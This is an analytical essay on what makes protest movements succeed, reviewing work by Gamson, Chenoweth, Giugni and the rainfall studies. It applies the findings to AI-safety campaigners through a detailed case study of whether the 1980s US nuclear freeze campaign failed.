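For *Democracy in the Making*, Kathleen Blee followed more than 60 new grassroots groups in Pittsburgh between 2003 and 2007, going to meetings that most scholars miss. She started when the groups had barely formed and didn't know whether they would last. Their causes included the Iraq war, drug abuse and animal rights, and some of the groups were conservative. According to a review by Hudson (2013), *Kathleen M. Blee, Democracy in the making*, she also held 60 long interviews, focus groups and conversations with activists, former activists and people on the fringes.

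Blee found that groups saw fewer things they could do as their members settled who they were. Early and sometimes accidental choices about whom to recruit or which issue to take up closed off options, and members later forgot they had existed. Some groups reconsidered at turning points, but most of the time they stayed on the path they had started. Hudson retells one case in which only the unofficial leader came to a meeting. She went through the agenda anyway, debated aloud with herself and made a series of decisions, which the others accepted as legitimate the next time they met.

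A historian who interviews the veterans of a successful movement will therefore hear about the choices they made and little about those they stopped considering, which is another reason to distrust memoirs as evidence of strategy. It also suggests that young AI groups should examine their first decisions carefully. The founders of Stop AI left PauseAI over whether to break the law, and each organisation has since recruited people who agree with its position, which makes that position harder to reconsider. But Blee's evidence comes from one city and concerns how groups develop, so it cannot show which early choices would have led to victory.

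### Gamson's 53 challengers

Gamson also carried out the classic study of which groups win. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he took a random sample of 53 groups from the hundreds of American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. These were organised outsiders who wanted something from people with power over them. Because he sampled without regard to results, the study included groups that almost nobody remembers.

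Gamson used two measures of success. A group won *acceptance* if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It won *new advantages* if the people it spoke for gained benefits during the challenge or its aftermath. Gamson called the outcome a full response if a group won both, co-optation if it won only acceptance, pre-emption if it won only new advantages, and collapse if it won neither.

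The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that 58% of the American protest groups Gamson sampled won acceptance, new advantages or both. This is the closest figure we have to a base rate for such groups, but it overstates their success. It includes co-opted groups, so an AI safety group that won a seat on an advisory panel but changed no policy would count as a success. Gamson could also sample only groups that had left enough of a record for historians to find.

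Those missing groups could greatly change the success rate. Suppose that 58% of movements win something. If only one threatened community in 20 produces a movement, as McAdam counted, about 3% of threatened communities will organise and win something. If 10 in 20 do, as Wright and Boudet counted, the figure is 29%. The two samples cover different periods and kinds of conflict, so neither figure estimates a real success rate, but the definition of a movement alone can produce a tenfold difference.

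Gamson compared the groups that won with those that lost. Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, as did groups that offered benefits only to members and groups that were bureaucratic and centralised. A group counted as bureaucratic if it had a written constitution, a list of members and at least three internal levels. About 43% of all the groups formally split, and these were less likely to succeed. Groups that tried to remove their opponents from power did worse than groups that wanted them to change a policy. Groups that used disruption or violence did better than average, though the link was stronger for nonviolent disruption. Groups that suffered violence did worse.

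Gamson printed his data in the book, so others could test these claims. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), a review of research on what movements achieve, reports that most of the reanalyses supported Gamson at least in part. Steedly and Foley found that success depended most on not trying to displace the opponent, followed by the number of allies, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions. Mirowsky and Ross found that factors under the protesters' control mattered more than outside support or the general situation. They also found that bureaucracy and central leadership helped a group win acceptance but not new advantages, perhaps because officials like to have someone identifiable to talk to.

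Jack Goldstone reached a very different result from the same data. After correcting what he considered errors of method, he found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success and that groups tended to win during national crises. If Goldstone is right, running a group well does little to improve its prospects, and groups mostly have to wait for a crisis. The dispute is hard to settle because 53 groups are too few to separate a dozen overlapping causes. The reanalyses that support Gamson are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all use the same small sample. They show that several methods give similar answers for these groups, but not that the answers would hold for other groups.

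Studies outside Gamson's sample conflict on whether disruption works. In Italy between 1878 and 1903, violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful ones, but a study of French strikes found the opposite. Cress and Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless people and found that they succeeded either through disruption, when they had allies on the city council, or through quiet tactics, in cities that already had a record of responding to homelessness. Schumaker's study of 212 American protests, however, found that disruption worked better when outsiders stayed away or were unsympathetic than when they supported the protesters. Giugni concludes that a tactic that works in one political setting may fail in another. That is probably true, but campaigners can make little use of it until researchers agree on which settings favour which tactic.

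Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward challenged Gamson's advice on organisation more directly. In their study of poor people's movements, they argued that the poor win concessions by disrupting institutions. They also argued that building a mass-membership organisation takes time away from disruption and makes leaders depend on elites for money. They based their argument on a few large American movements, so it has a higher risk of selection bias than Gamson's.

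Judging whether a movement succeeded is difficult even when the records are good. The Townsend Movement of the 1930s failed by its own standard, because it never won the $200 a month it demanded for every American over 60. But it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave financial help to the elderly, so by most other standards it did a great deal of good. Giugni adds that members of a single movement often disagree about its goals, so some can see a result as a victory while others see it as a defeat.

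### Resistance campaigns and the 3.5% rule

The best-known dataset that includes failures covers much larger conflicts. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which sought to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede from a state. In 2008 they reported that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argued that nonviolence lowers the physical and moral barriers to joining, so nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, including some the government relies on.

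Chenoweth drew the "3.5% rule", which many activists now repeat, from these data. No campaign had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. That share is about 12 million people in the United States and about 2.4 million in Britain, where PauseAI's London march drew hundreds.

Reaching 3.5% is neither necessary nor quite sufficient for success. Chenoweth later identified two campaigns that passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011, and pointed out that most successful campaigns never reached it. Few campaigns get that big, and a perfect record over a small number of cases proves little. If 20 campaigns passed a threshold and all of them won, the true failure rate above it could still be as high as 14%. Some movements may also grow that large because they are about to win, since people who stayed at home while a movement was weak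 may join at that point. Chenoweth has cautioned against treating the figure as a target. A campaign for a law in a democracy also differs a great deal from one to overthrow a dictator.

Success rates have also fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns to change a regime or win independence succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8%. Chenoweth suggested that recent nonviolent campaigns were smaller at their peak and relied too heavily on street demonstrations, and that governments had learned to divide and outlast them. An organiser who takes the successes of 1989 as a model is therefore drawing on a period when such campaigns succeeded unusually often.

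Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, asks whether Chenoweth and Stephan missed enough failures to change their main result. A violent rebellion attracts attention even if it loses, but a peaceful campaign may attract almost none unless it topples a government. The missing cases should therefore mostly be peaceful campaigns that failed, and leaving them out makes nonviolence look more effective than it is. Some direct evidence of this comes from Fabrice Lehoucq, who listed 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Of these, 11 were nonviolent, and only 3 of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had gaps, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for inclusion.

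Dworschak reran the eight main statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book and got the same numbers. In three of the models, though, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant by itself. The book had marked it as significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant together. Dworschak then tested the fullest model in which nonviolence still had a significant effect, which covers the 134 campaigns with complete data. He added imaginary failed campaigns modelled on 28 real nonviolent failures that the original analysis had dropped for lack of data, and repeated this test 10,000 times. Adding a single failed campaign was usually enough to make the effect insignificant.

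This is a serious criticism of the model, but one forgotten campaign would not wipe out the estimated advantage of nonviolence. The result was significant only at about the 7% level, so a small change could push it past the 10% threshold that Chenoweth and Stephan used. The model estimates that nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, with an uncertainty range from slightly below 1, which would mean no benefit, to about 7. Adding one more failure barely changes these figures.

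The simple comparison of success rates is much less sensitive to missing failures. For the nonviolent success rate to fall from 53% to 26%, the researchers would have to have missed slightly more failed nonviolent campaigns than the total number of nonviolent campaigns they found. Chenoweth and Stephan ran a similar check and reached a similar conclusion. But a simple comparison doesn't account for the possibility that peaceful campaigns arise where governments are already weak or restrained. The statistical models are meant to account for this, but they also hold the number of participants constant, which is a problem because nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting participants. When Dworschak removed that variable, the advantage of nonviolence grew and it would have taken more missing failures to erase it, but an unmeasured difference between campaigns could more easily explain it.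 He concludes that the data don't show nonviolence to be more effective than violence, and stresses that they don't show the reverse either.

### Campaigns to change a policy

Most AI campaigners want a law or a treaty, so studies of policy campaigns are a closer match. Marco Giugni's *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004) followed the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from the 1970s to the 1990s. Giugni compared protest levels with later policy changes year by year, so quiet and unsuccessful years carried the same weight as famous ones.

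Giugni tested three ways protest might change policy: directly, by first winning over the public or political allies who then bring about the change, or only when it coincides with favourable public opinion and powerful allies. The evidence best supported the third, and protest alone had little effect. The ecology movement had the most influence and the peace movement the least, probably because governments concede less to protesters on defence than on pollution. If governments treat advanced AI mainly as a matter of national security, the peace movement's discouraging record may be the better guide for AI advocates.

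Working on the inside does not guarantee success either. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues interviewed a random sample of Washington lobbyists and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues, many of which never reached the news, for four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten, but when it did change, the change was usually large. The side with more money did not reliably win, partly because rich and poor organisations often worked together. The side that defended existing policy had a strong advantage.

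A list of insider victories therefore needs the same correction as a list of successful marches. ControlAI can count the legislators who support it, but Baumgartner's results suggest that most efforts to change federal policy stall even when professional lobbyists support them. The advantage of existing policy would also protect an AI law once campaigners had won it. Baumgartner's sample has survivorship bias too, because it includes only issues that had already attracted a lobbyist.

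### Rain on protest days

All these studies have trouble isolating the effect of protest, because campaigns that protest differ from campaigns that don't, and places with large protests may already have been moving in the protesters' direction. Some economists and political scientists use rainfall to get round this problem. Rain keeps people at home, and whether a county gets more rain than usual on a given day is close to random. If counties that stayed dry on the day of a national protest later vote differently from counties that had unexpected rain, the protest is a likely cause.

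Michael Dickens found five studies of this kind and reviewed them in *Do Protests Work* (2025). The table gives some of their main results as Dickens reports them. A positive number means that better weather for protest helped the protesters' side. In the last row, a positive number would mean that violent protest helped their side.

| Protest | Outcome | Effect in percentage points (standard error) |
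|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 (0.69) |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | +2.48 (0.64) |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental protection | +0.90 (0.53) |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 (1.2) |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic share of the white vote | −5.56 (2.48) |

The best check on the method is a placebo test. Rain should predict later votes only if it fell on the day of the protest. The economists who studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, tried 627 other dates and found that rain on almost none of them had as large an effect. Rain in 2009 also did not predict how people had voted in 2008, before the protests. The Earth Day study also passed this test. Counties where it rained on 22 April 1970 had more birth defects a decade later, and rain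 on other days did not predict this. That result would make sense if the demonstrations led to less pollution, but the direct evidence on pollution was thinner, since only one of the five pollutants measured showed a clear effect.

*Weather to protest*, the Black Lives Matter study by Klein Teeselink and Melios, did badly on this test. They tried nine other periods, and in six of them rain seemed to predict the change in votes. In one, a month before the protests began, the effect was almost as large as in the protest period. They suggested this was because wet weather in spring often continues into summer. Dickens was not convinced and left the study out of his main calculations. In the published abstract, Klein Teeselink and Melios still conclude that the protests raised the Democratic vote, and they support the rainfall results with a comparison of how counties changed over time. The Women's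 March study has a different weakness. Rain did not predict attendance, so the study used an algorithm to choose a mixture of weather measures that did, which leaves more room for error.

Dickens combined the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and found an average gain of 1.6 percentage points for the protesters' side. To test how unpublished studies might change this, he added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The average fell to 0.8 points and was only just statistically significant. He also estimated, from two studies, that the vote share shifts by about 12 points if another 1% of a county's population protests. That figure is probably too high because he attributed the whole effect of rain to lower attendance, when rain can also shorten a rally, worsen the mood and reduce press coverage.

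Dickens put the chance that protests work in some contexts at 90%. Before the review, he had thought the evidence was weak. He had donated to PauseAI US and said openly that he would prefer to find that protests work. He did not set his methods in advance, but he published the code and excluded a study that favoured his side.

Rain makes it more or less random which counties have a large protest, but researchers can use it only to study protests that already cover a whole country. This leaves the selection of movements uncorrected, since all five studies concern American movements that had survived the stages at which most efforts disappear. Dickens notes that such movements must also have had aims that many people found acceptable, so a more radical demand might do worse. Comparing counties also cannot detect an effect that is the same everywhere, such as irritation among people who see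 a march on television. Even if protest changes votes, it may not change laws. Özden's group, Social Change Lab, had earlier reviewed the wider literature and expressed low confidence that protest influences policy.

### Expert opinion and points of agreement

In 2023 Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* asked 120 academics what makes movements succeed. Of the tactical factors listed, they ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption highest, above media coverage and ambitious goals. But while 69% thought disruptive tactics effective for issues that already have high awareness and support, only 30% thought so for issues with high awareness and low support. They thought the most valuable organisational strength was the ability to grow quickly in response to events, and they named infighting and unclear political objectives as the main internal threats. Some objected to the exercise,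 including James Hamilton of the University of Georgia, who gave every intermediate goal the same score because, he said, movements are "radically contextual".

These answers are based on the experts' reading of the research, so they don't test it independently. If Rojas and McAdam are right that scholars mostly study movements that mobilised and won, experts will have absorbed the same bias. Counting studies has a similar flaw. A commenter on *Protest movements*, a forum post about Social Change Lab's research, objected that its literature review judged the strength of evidence by the number of studies in favour. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of a tactic that does nothing, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance.

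The most broadly supported conclusion is that outside conditions matter a great deal. Goldstone found this in the groups Gamson studied, Giugni in three movements over two decades, and Cress and Snow in organisations of homeless people. The experts' emphasis on reacting quickly to events is consistent with it. These researchers used different cases and methods, and all included failures. They disagree about how much a movement's own choices add.

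The case for large, peaceful protest is also fairly good, at least as a way to win votes and sympathy. The rainfall studies support it, and 90% of the experts thought that nonviolent climate protests aimed at governments were at least somewhat effective. Orazani and colleagues combined 16 studies, most of them laboratory experiments in which people read about a protest, and found that nonviolent protest increased support for the cause. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published work and 0.22 in unpublished work, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for the type of protest.

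Gamson's data and the survey both support the claim that unity and clear, limited goals help movements succeed. The two sources are not fully independent, because Gamson's book is among the most cited in the field and many of the experts will have learned the point from it. The rainfall studies can't be used to test this claim.

The evidence is least consistent for disruption, which the experts ranked first. Gamson found that disruptive groups won more often, Goldstone found no such effect in the same groups, and later studies reach different conclusions about when disruption helps. None of the rainfall studies examined a blockade, an occupation or a hunger strike, which are the tactics AI campaigners disagree about most.

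## Whether the nuclear freeze campaign failed

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze did most of what the research on protest seems to recommend. It was large and peaceful, about 70% of the public supported it, and it kept to one clear demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The two governments never signed such an agreement, but five years after the campaign's biggest rally they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Irreplaceable, which organised the walkout to "Freeze AI Now", treats the campaign as a victory. Whether it was a victory depends on the rule for coding outcomes and on how much of the later disarmament the campaign caused.

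### Forsberg's proposal and its spread

Randall Forsberg entered arms control as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There, according to Bradford Martin's *Calling to Halt* (2011), she learned that test ban talks had broken down over the number of inspections per year. The Americans insisted on seven and the Soviets would allow only three, and she wondered why they had not settled on five.

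In December 1979 Forsberg, by then a defence researcher, addressed a meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large antinuclear coalition. Its main member groups were already asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she advised them to ask both superpowers to stop, because most Americans would then agree. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980. Because it asked both sides to halt, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted America to disarm alone. Others had suggested a freeze before, including President Johnson in the 1960s.

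Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then Middle America, and to enter electoral politics only after that. Local activists didn't wait, and in November 1980 they put the freeze to voters in 62 towns in western Massachusetts and won in 59. Ronald Reagan, who wanted a military build-up, won the presidency on the same day. According to Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, 30 of the 33 communities that voted on the freeze and went for Reagan also backed the freeze, so evidently many people supported both.

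At the first national conference, in March 1981, activists disagreed about whether the freeze was a goal in itself or a first step towards challenging militarism. Forsberg hoped for the wider challenge, but she also wanted a movement that was "very middle class", and the conference kept the demand narrow. The organisers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St Louis.

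Support peaked in 1982. In March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York, the largest political rally in US history until then. Even the higher estimate was only about 0.4% of the US population, below the 3.5% threshold in Chenoweth's rule.

That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on non-binding freeze measures. The freeze lost only in Arizona and in three of the local votes. David Cortright, a veteran of the disarmament movement, writes in a 2025 essay for the Kroc Institute at Notre Dame that more than 18 million people voted and 60% were in favour.

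The most prominent contest was in California, Reagan's home state, where the campaign spent about $2 million on advertising and won by 52% to 48%. Harold Willens, a businessman who paid for much of it, had pushed colleagues to drop a line about moving money from weapons to social needs, because polls suggested they would lose almost 10% of voters by including it. One activist complained that the advertising had not built local networks that could send a congressman 100 letters at short notice. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed the measure, to the Senate.

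### What Congress voted for

In early 1982 Representative Edward Markey and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced freeze resolutions. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that Reagan's delay in proposing limits on long-range weapons had left a void that freeze supporters tried to fill. That June the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 26 to 9 for a freeze (The Christian Science Monitor, *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected one just before the Central Park rally (The Christian Science Monitor, *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal*, 1982).

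The main votes that followed concerned both the freeze and the MX, a new missile with ten warheads that was central to Reagan's build-up.

| Date | Chamber | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replaces the freeze with a call for reductions, as Reagan wanted | 204–202 |
| 7 December 1982 | House | Removes $988 million for the MX | 245–176 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Passes an amended freeze resolution | 278–149 |
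| 24 May 1983 | House | Approves spending on the MX | 239–186 |
| 25 May 1983 | Senate | Approves spending on the MX | 59–39 |
| July 1983 | House | Refuses to cut $2.6 billion for the first 27 MX missiles | 220–207 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Sets aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | 58–40 |
| March 1985 | House | Releases $1.5 billion for 21 more MX missiles | 217–210 |

Reagan lobbied House members by telephone before the August 1982 vote on the freeze. "We've just won it 204 to 202," he wrote in his diary (Reagan Foundation, 1982). TIME's *START* reports that the United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada the same day, its eleventh test of the year.

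The freeze gained 26 votes in the House in the November elections, and the House passed the resolution the following May after 42 hours of debate. By then opponents had changed much of it. According to the summary at Voteview, an archive of congressional votes, the resolution left American and Soviet negotiators to decide "when and how" to freeze. It also let the United States replace old weapons one for one, station new missiles in Europe, and go on modernising its weapons until both countries ratified an agreement. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* describes a further amendment that would cancel any freeze unless arms reductions followed within "a reasonable, specified period of time". Bob Michel, the Republican leader, told the House that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". Reagan called the result "greatly improved" but still rejected it, according to The Press' *N-freeze call fails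 to thaw Reagan* (1983).

Twenty days later the House approved money for the MX missile, with 239 votes in favor. Since 278 members had voted for the freeze resolution and the House has 435 seats, at least 82 members must have voted for both (278 + 239 − 435), almost 30% of those who had supported the resolution.

The House vote against the MX missile in December 1982 looks more like a victory for the campaign. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, though they noted that Congress had only delayed the money. Geraldine Ferraro, a Democrat who had twice voted for the missile, switched sides, citing her support for the freeze. But The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*, which quotes her, attributes the final blow to "dense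 pack", a plan to crowd the missiles together in Wyoming. Members compared it to the rows of American aircraft that Japan destroyed at Pearl Harbor. By May 1983 a presidential commission had made new recommendations, and a House with more freeze supporters approved the money. The basing plan therefore probably mattered more in December than the freeze campaign did.

Opposition to the MX missile did grow. The House majority supporting it fell from 53 votes in May 1983 to 13 in July, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983), and to 7 in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985).

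The freeze got no further after the Senate set it aside. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform. The campaign's electoral arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan that year, but he won easily. Press coverage fell rapidly after 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, to form what is now Peace Action.

### How politicians absorbed the demand

Reagan's aides discussed fighting the campaign and adopting its language, and the administration did both. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, led a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

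Maar found memos in Reagan's presidential library that describe the subtler approach. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the White House would "win the propaganda battle" if it adopted the word "freeze". Red Cavaney wrote in a memo of 16 April 1982 that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the movement completely. He advised colleagues not to deride people who might support a freeze on moral grounds, and to reach the public through the press and friendly think tanks.

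Allies in Congress used the same method. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a rival "freeze" that would take effect only after large reductions to equal levels. Activists called such proposals the "phony freeze". When the House chose the administration's wording in August 1982, Reagan welcomed the vote as "strong support for our negotiators" (Reagan Library, 1982). He even presented the MX vote of May 1983 as part of an effort to "reduce the level of nuclear weapons" (Reagan Library, 1983).

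In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, which critics called Star Wars. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him in July 1982 that the technology would be a "uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. Maar and Martin both think the plan took away the movement's momentum by letting Reagan, too, promise a world without nuclear danger. If Teller's argument influenced Reagan, the freeze campaign helped win support for a new weapons programme.

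The missile defence plan may not have done the campaign much damage. The House passed the freeze resolution six weeks after the plan was announced. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a freeze, almost the same as in 1982. The plan therefore did not turn the public against a freeze that year, though it may have given politicians and reporters something else to discuss.

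The sociologist David Meyer attributes the nuclear freeze campaign's decline to how American government handles dissent. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), Meyer traces this to political institutions that reflect James Madison's ideas. Meyer's *How to Save the World* (2024) describes the process. Most of the time, experts make nuclear policy and the public ignores it. When experts disagree sharply, those losing the argument appeal to the public, and a movement can grow. It shrinks once officials seem able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it, because people see less need for the trouble and expense of mass protest.

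Arms talks suit this purpose well because a government can plausibly claim to share the protesters' aims. After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the superpowers moved their tests underground and tested more often than before. A publisher later reprinted part of Meyer's book on the freeze as "The Smothering Embrace", according to Meyer's publication list at UC Irvine.

In *Seismic Impact*, Reed (2024) puts more of the blame on supporters, arguing that they gave up too easily when Congress and the president blocked them. Meyer's theory implies that the campaign lost energy because it seemed to be winning, whereas Reed's implies that it lost energy because it was losing. The timing fits both theories, since the campaign won in the House and lost in the Senate within six months.

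Martin gives a third explanation, that the campaign was too polite. It had no radical flank, so politicians felt no pressure to make concessions to the moderates. The European movement offers a rough comparison. At Greenham Common in England, women camped outside an air base that was due to receive American cruise missiles. They blockaded the base, and in December 1982 they brought 30,000 people to surround it. NATO deployed its new missiles in Europe anyway. Europe differed in other ways, but its experience gives little reason to think militancy would have won the freeze.

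### Four ways to score the campaign

How successful the freeze campaign looks depends on what a researcher measures and when she stops measuring. The table compares the end of 1984, when Reagan had just won re-election, with the end of 1992. It includes events whether or not the campaign caused them.

| Measure | End of 1984 | End of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand enacted | No. The House had passed a weak, non-binding version and the Senate had refused | In part. There was no freeze treaty, but both countries had stopped testing |
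| Weapons programmes stopped | No. Congress was paying for the MX, and new missiles were in Europe | In part. The MX had stopped at 50 missiles, and the new missiles had left Europe |
| Government conduct changed | Yes, in public statements. Reagan said that nobody could win a nuclear war | Yes. Washington and Moscow were negotiating large cuts |
| Treaties signed | None | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons |

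Researchers would call the nuclear freeze campaign a failure in 1984 whether they looked at its demands or counted arms control treaties. By 1992, when the campaign no longer existed under its own name, they would call it at best a partial success if they looked only at its demands, but a triumph if they counted treaties.

Participants, historians and politicians disagree widely about whether the freeze campaign failed. Howard Lisnoff, who canvassed for the freeze in Rhode Island, wrote in CounterPunch that the effort amounted to "less than nothing" because the movement made no demands on power and Reagan completely ignored it. Maar's documents contradict the claim about Reagan. Wittner concludes that the movement had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. George Bush thought the demand itself was harmful, and ZNetwork reports him saying that if the country had listened to the "nuclear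 freezers", "we'd still have the Cold War today".

Even a single measure can overstate what the freeze campaign achieved. Cortright says campaigners helped cut the MX from 200 missiles to 50. But by May 1983 Reagan was planning only 100, according to NZPA's *Senate passes MX cash vote*, so the later fight in Congress can account for at most the fall from 100 to 50, a third of the total reduction. Moreover, Cortright attributes the cut to a separate campaign against the MX, which overlapped with the freeze campaign.

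Meyer would count the periods when antinuclear movements won some restraint as "modest wins". He argues that large movements always include people who want far more than any government will grant, so disappointments are easier to find than victories. He proposes looking for changes in military doctrine, weapons development, spending, arms control, political speech and culture. This is fairer than requiring total success, but it makes failure hard to detect, because at least one item on so long a list will probably move in the right direction over ten years. A researcher who uses this test should decide in advance which changes would count, and look just as hard for changes in the wrong direction. For the freeze, those would include continued growth in military spending and the start of a missile defence programme.

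### What moved Reagan and Gorbachev

The evidence that the campaign had an effect is strongest for Reagan's public statements. Early in his presidency, officials spoke of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. On 17 April 1982, a month after the freeze reached Congress, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters, "I'm with you." Cavaney's memo, from the day before, probably came too late to shape the speech but shows what aides were thinking. That month, National Security Adviser William Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so he could not have caused the change. Reagan may have believed all along that a nuclear war could not be won, but the memos show why his staff wanted him to say so publicly.

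The same documents provide much less evidence about policy. They come mostly from aides who dealt with the press, elections and outside groups. These aides had reason to take a popular movement seriously, and perhaps to exaggerate its importance. A memo about how to defeat the freeze does not show that Reagan changed what he was willing to offer Moscow.

The American freeze campaign is more likely to have influenced Reagan's proposal to cut long-range weapons, which he announced in May 1982 at the height of the campaign, than his earlier "zero option". Under the zero option, which he proposed in 1981, NATO would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The 1987 treaty followed much the same idea. But in March 1982, months after the proposal, a *Newsweek* poll found that 43% of Americans had not heard of the freeze campaign. In a passage reproduced by the History News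 Network, Reagan recalled that his secretary of state wanted early talks "partly because of concerns in West Germany and European countries". European protest is therefore a more likely influence on the zero option. According to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Maar cites, most observers at the time saw both offers as ways to stall.

Other historians attribute the change to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar answers that on nuclear diplomacy Reagan was content to perform policies that others had written. Yet two of Reagan's best-known initiatives, missile defence and the elimination of all nuclear weapons, surprised his own secretary of state, George Shultz. Reagan raised the second in the autumn of 1983, when he told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose it to the Soviet leader. Wittner treats this remark as a response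 to protest. The mention of arms control supports Wittner, but "hotter" may refer to relations with Moscow, which had just shot down a Korean airliner. Reagan kept to the idea even though it horrified his advisers, which suggests that he was moved by conviction as well as politics.

The two explanations are compatible, and some recent historians combine them. In *Dreams for a Decade*, Stephanie Freeman argues that grassroots activists and abolitionists inside governments both shaped the arms policy of the 1980s, according to Air University's review. William Knoblauch's *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018) neither claims that protesters forced Reagan into arms control nor dismisses them for missing their goals, according to a review of the book. Protest may also have reached Reagan through culture. After watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, he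 wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". His staff drew up 26 ways to respond to the film.

The main difficulty in crediting the freeze campaign with the treaties is that all of them came after Gorbachev took power. Wittner replies that Western activists had influenced Gorbachev, and quotes him saying that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Reed agrees, and stresses the Soviet scientists who advised Gorbachev. Meyer usually distrusts leaders' accounts because leaders rarely admit to giving in to protest. But Gorbachev had an incentive to credit the activists, since praising Western peace groups helped his standing with the Western public.

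Gorbachev also gave Reagan a chance to accept part of the freeze. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and he extended the halt through 1986, but Reagan declined to join him. This counts against Wittner's description of Reagan as "boxed in" by the movement and Gorbachev, because a president under that much pressure would have found it hard to refuse.

Testing is nevertheless the part of the demand for which campaigners can best claim credit. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, *Physics Today*, 2026) describes how the halt to testing came about. Opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviets could hide explosions underground. In May 1986 Cochran proposed that American and Soviet scientists set up earthquake monitors around each other's test sites. The Americans began installing theirs in Kazakhstan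 that July. In August the House voted to halt all but the smallest tests for as long as the Soviets did the same. Markey, who had introduced the freeze resolution four years earlier, worked on the measure. The Senate took another six years to agree, and President Bush signed the halt into law in October 1992.

Each step in this account follows from the one before, and each had witnesses. But the three physicists were describing work they took part in, and Cortright, who was also an activist, credits the same law to a grassroots campaign against testing. The physicists' work and the campaign probably both helped. The physicists attribute the end of the Cold War arms race mainly to Gorbachev and say that they and many others "helped facilitate" the cuts.

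They also give a reason to doubt Wittner's claim that the movement secured its objectives. By 1989, safety worries after the Chernobyl accident had led the United States to shut down the reactors that made plutonium for its weapons, so one part of the freeze came about for reasons that had little to do with the campaign. Their evidence also casts doubt on Bush's view that the missile shield was certain to bankrupt Moscow, because Soviet scientists advised their government not to copy Reagan's shield and to rely on much cheaper countermeasures.

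Meyer suggests that the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control, which gave Gorbachev room for reform at home, and that this reform ended the Cold War. This is possible, but each step needs evidence, and the evidence gets weaker after the first. The campaign very probably changed how Reagan talked about nuclear war and may have hastened his offer on long-range weapons. Its part in the 1987 treaty was at most indirect.

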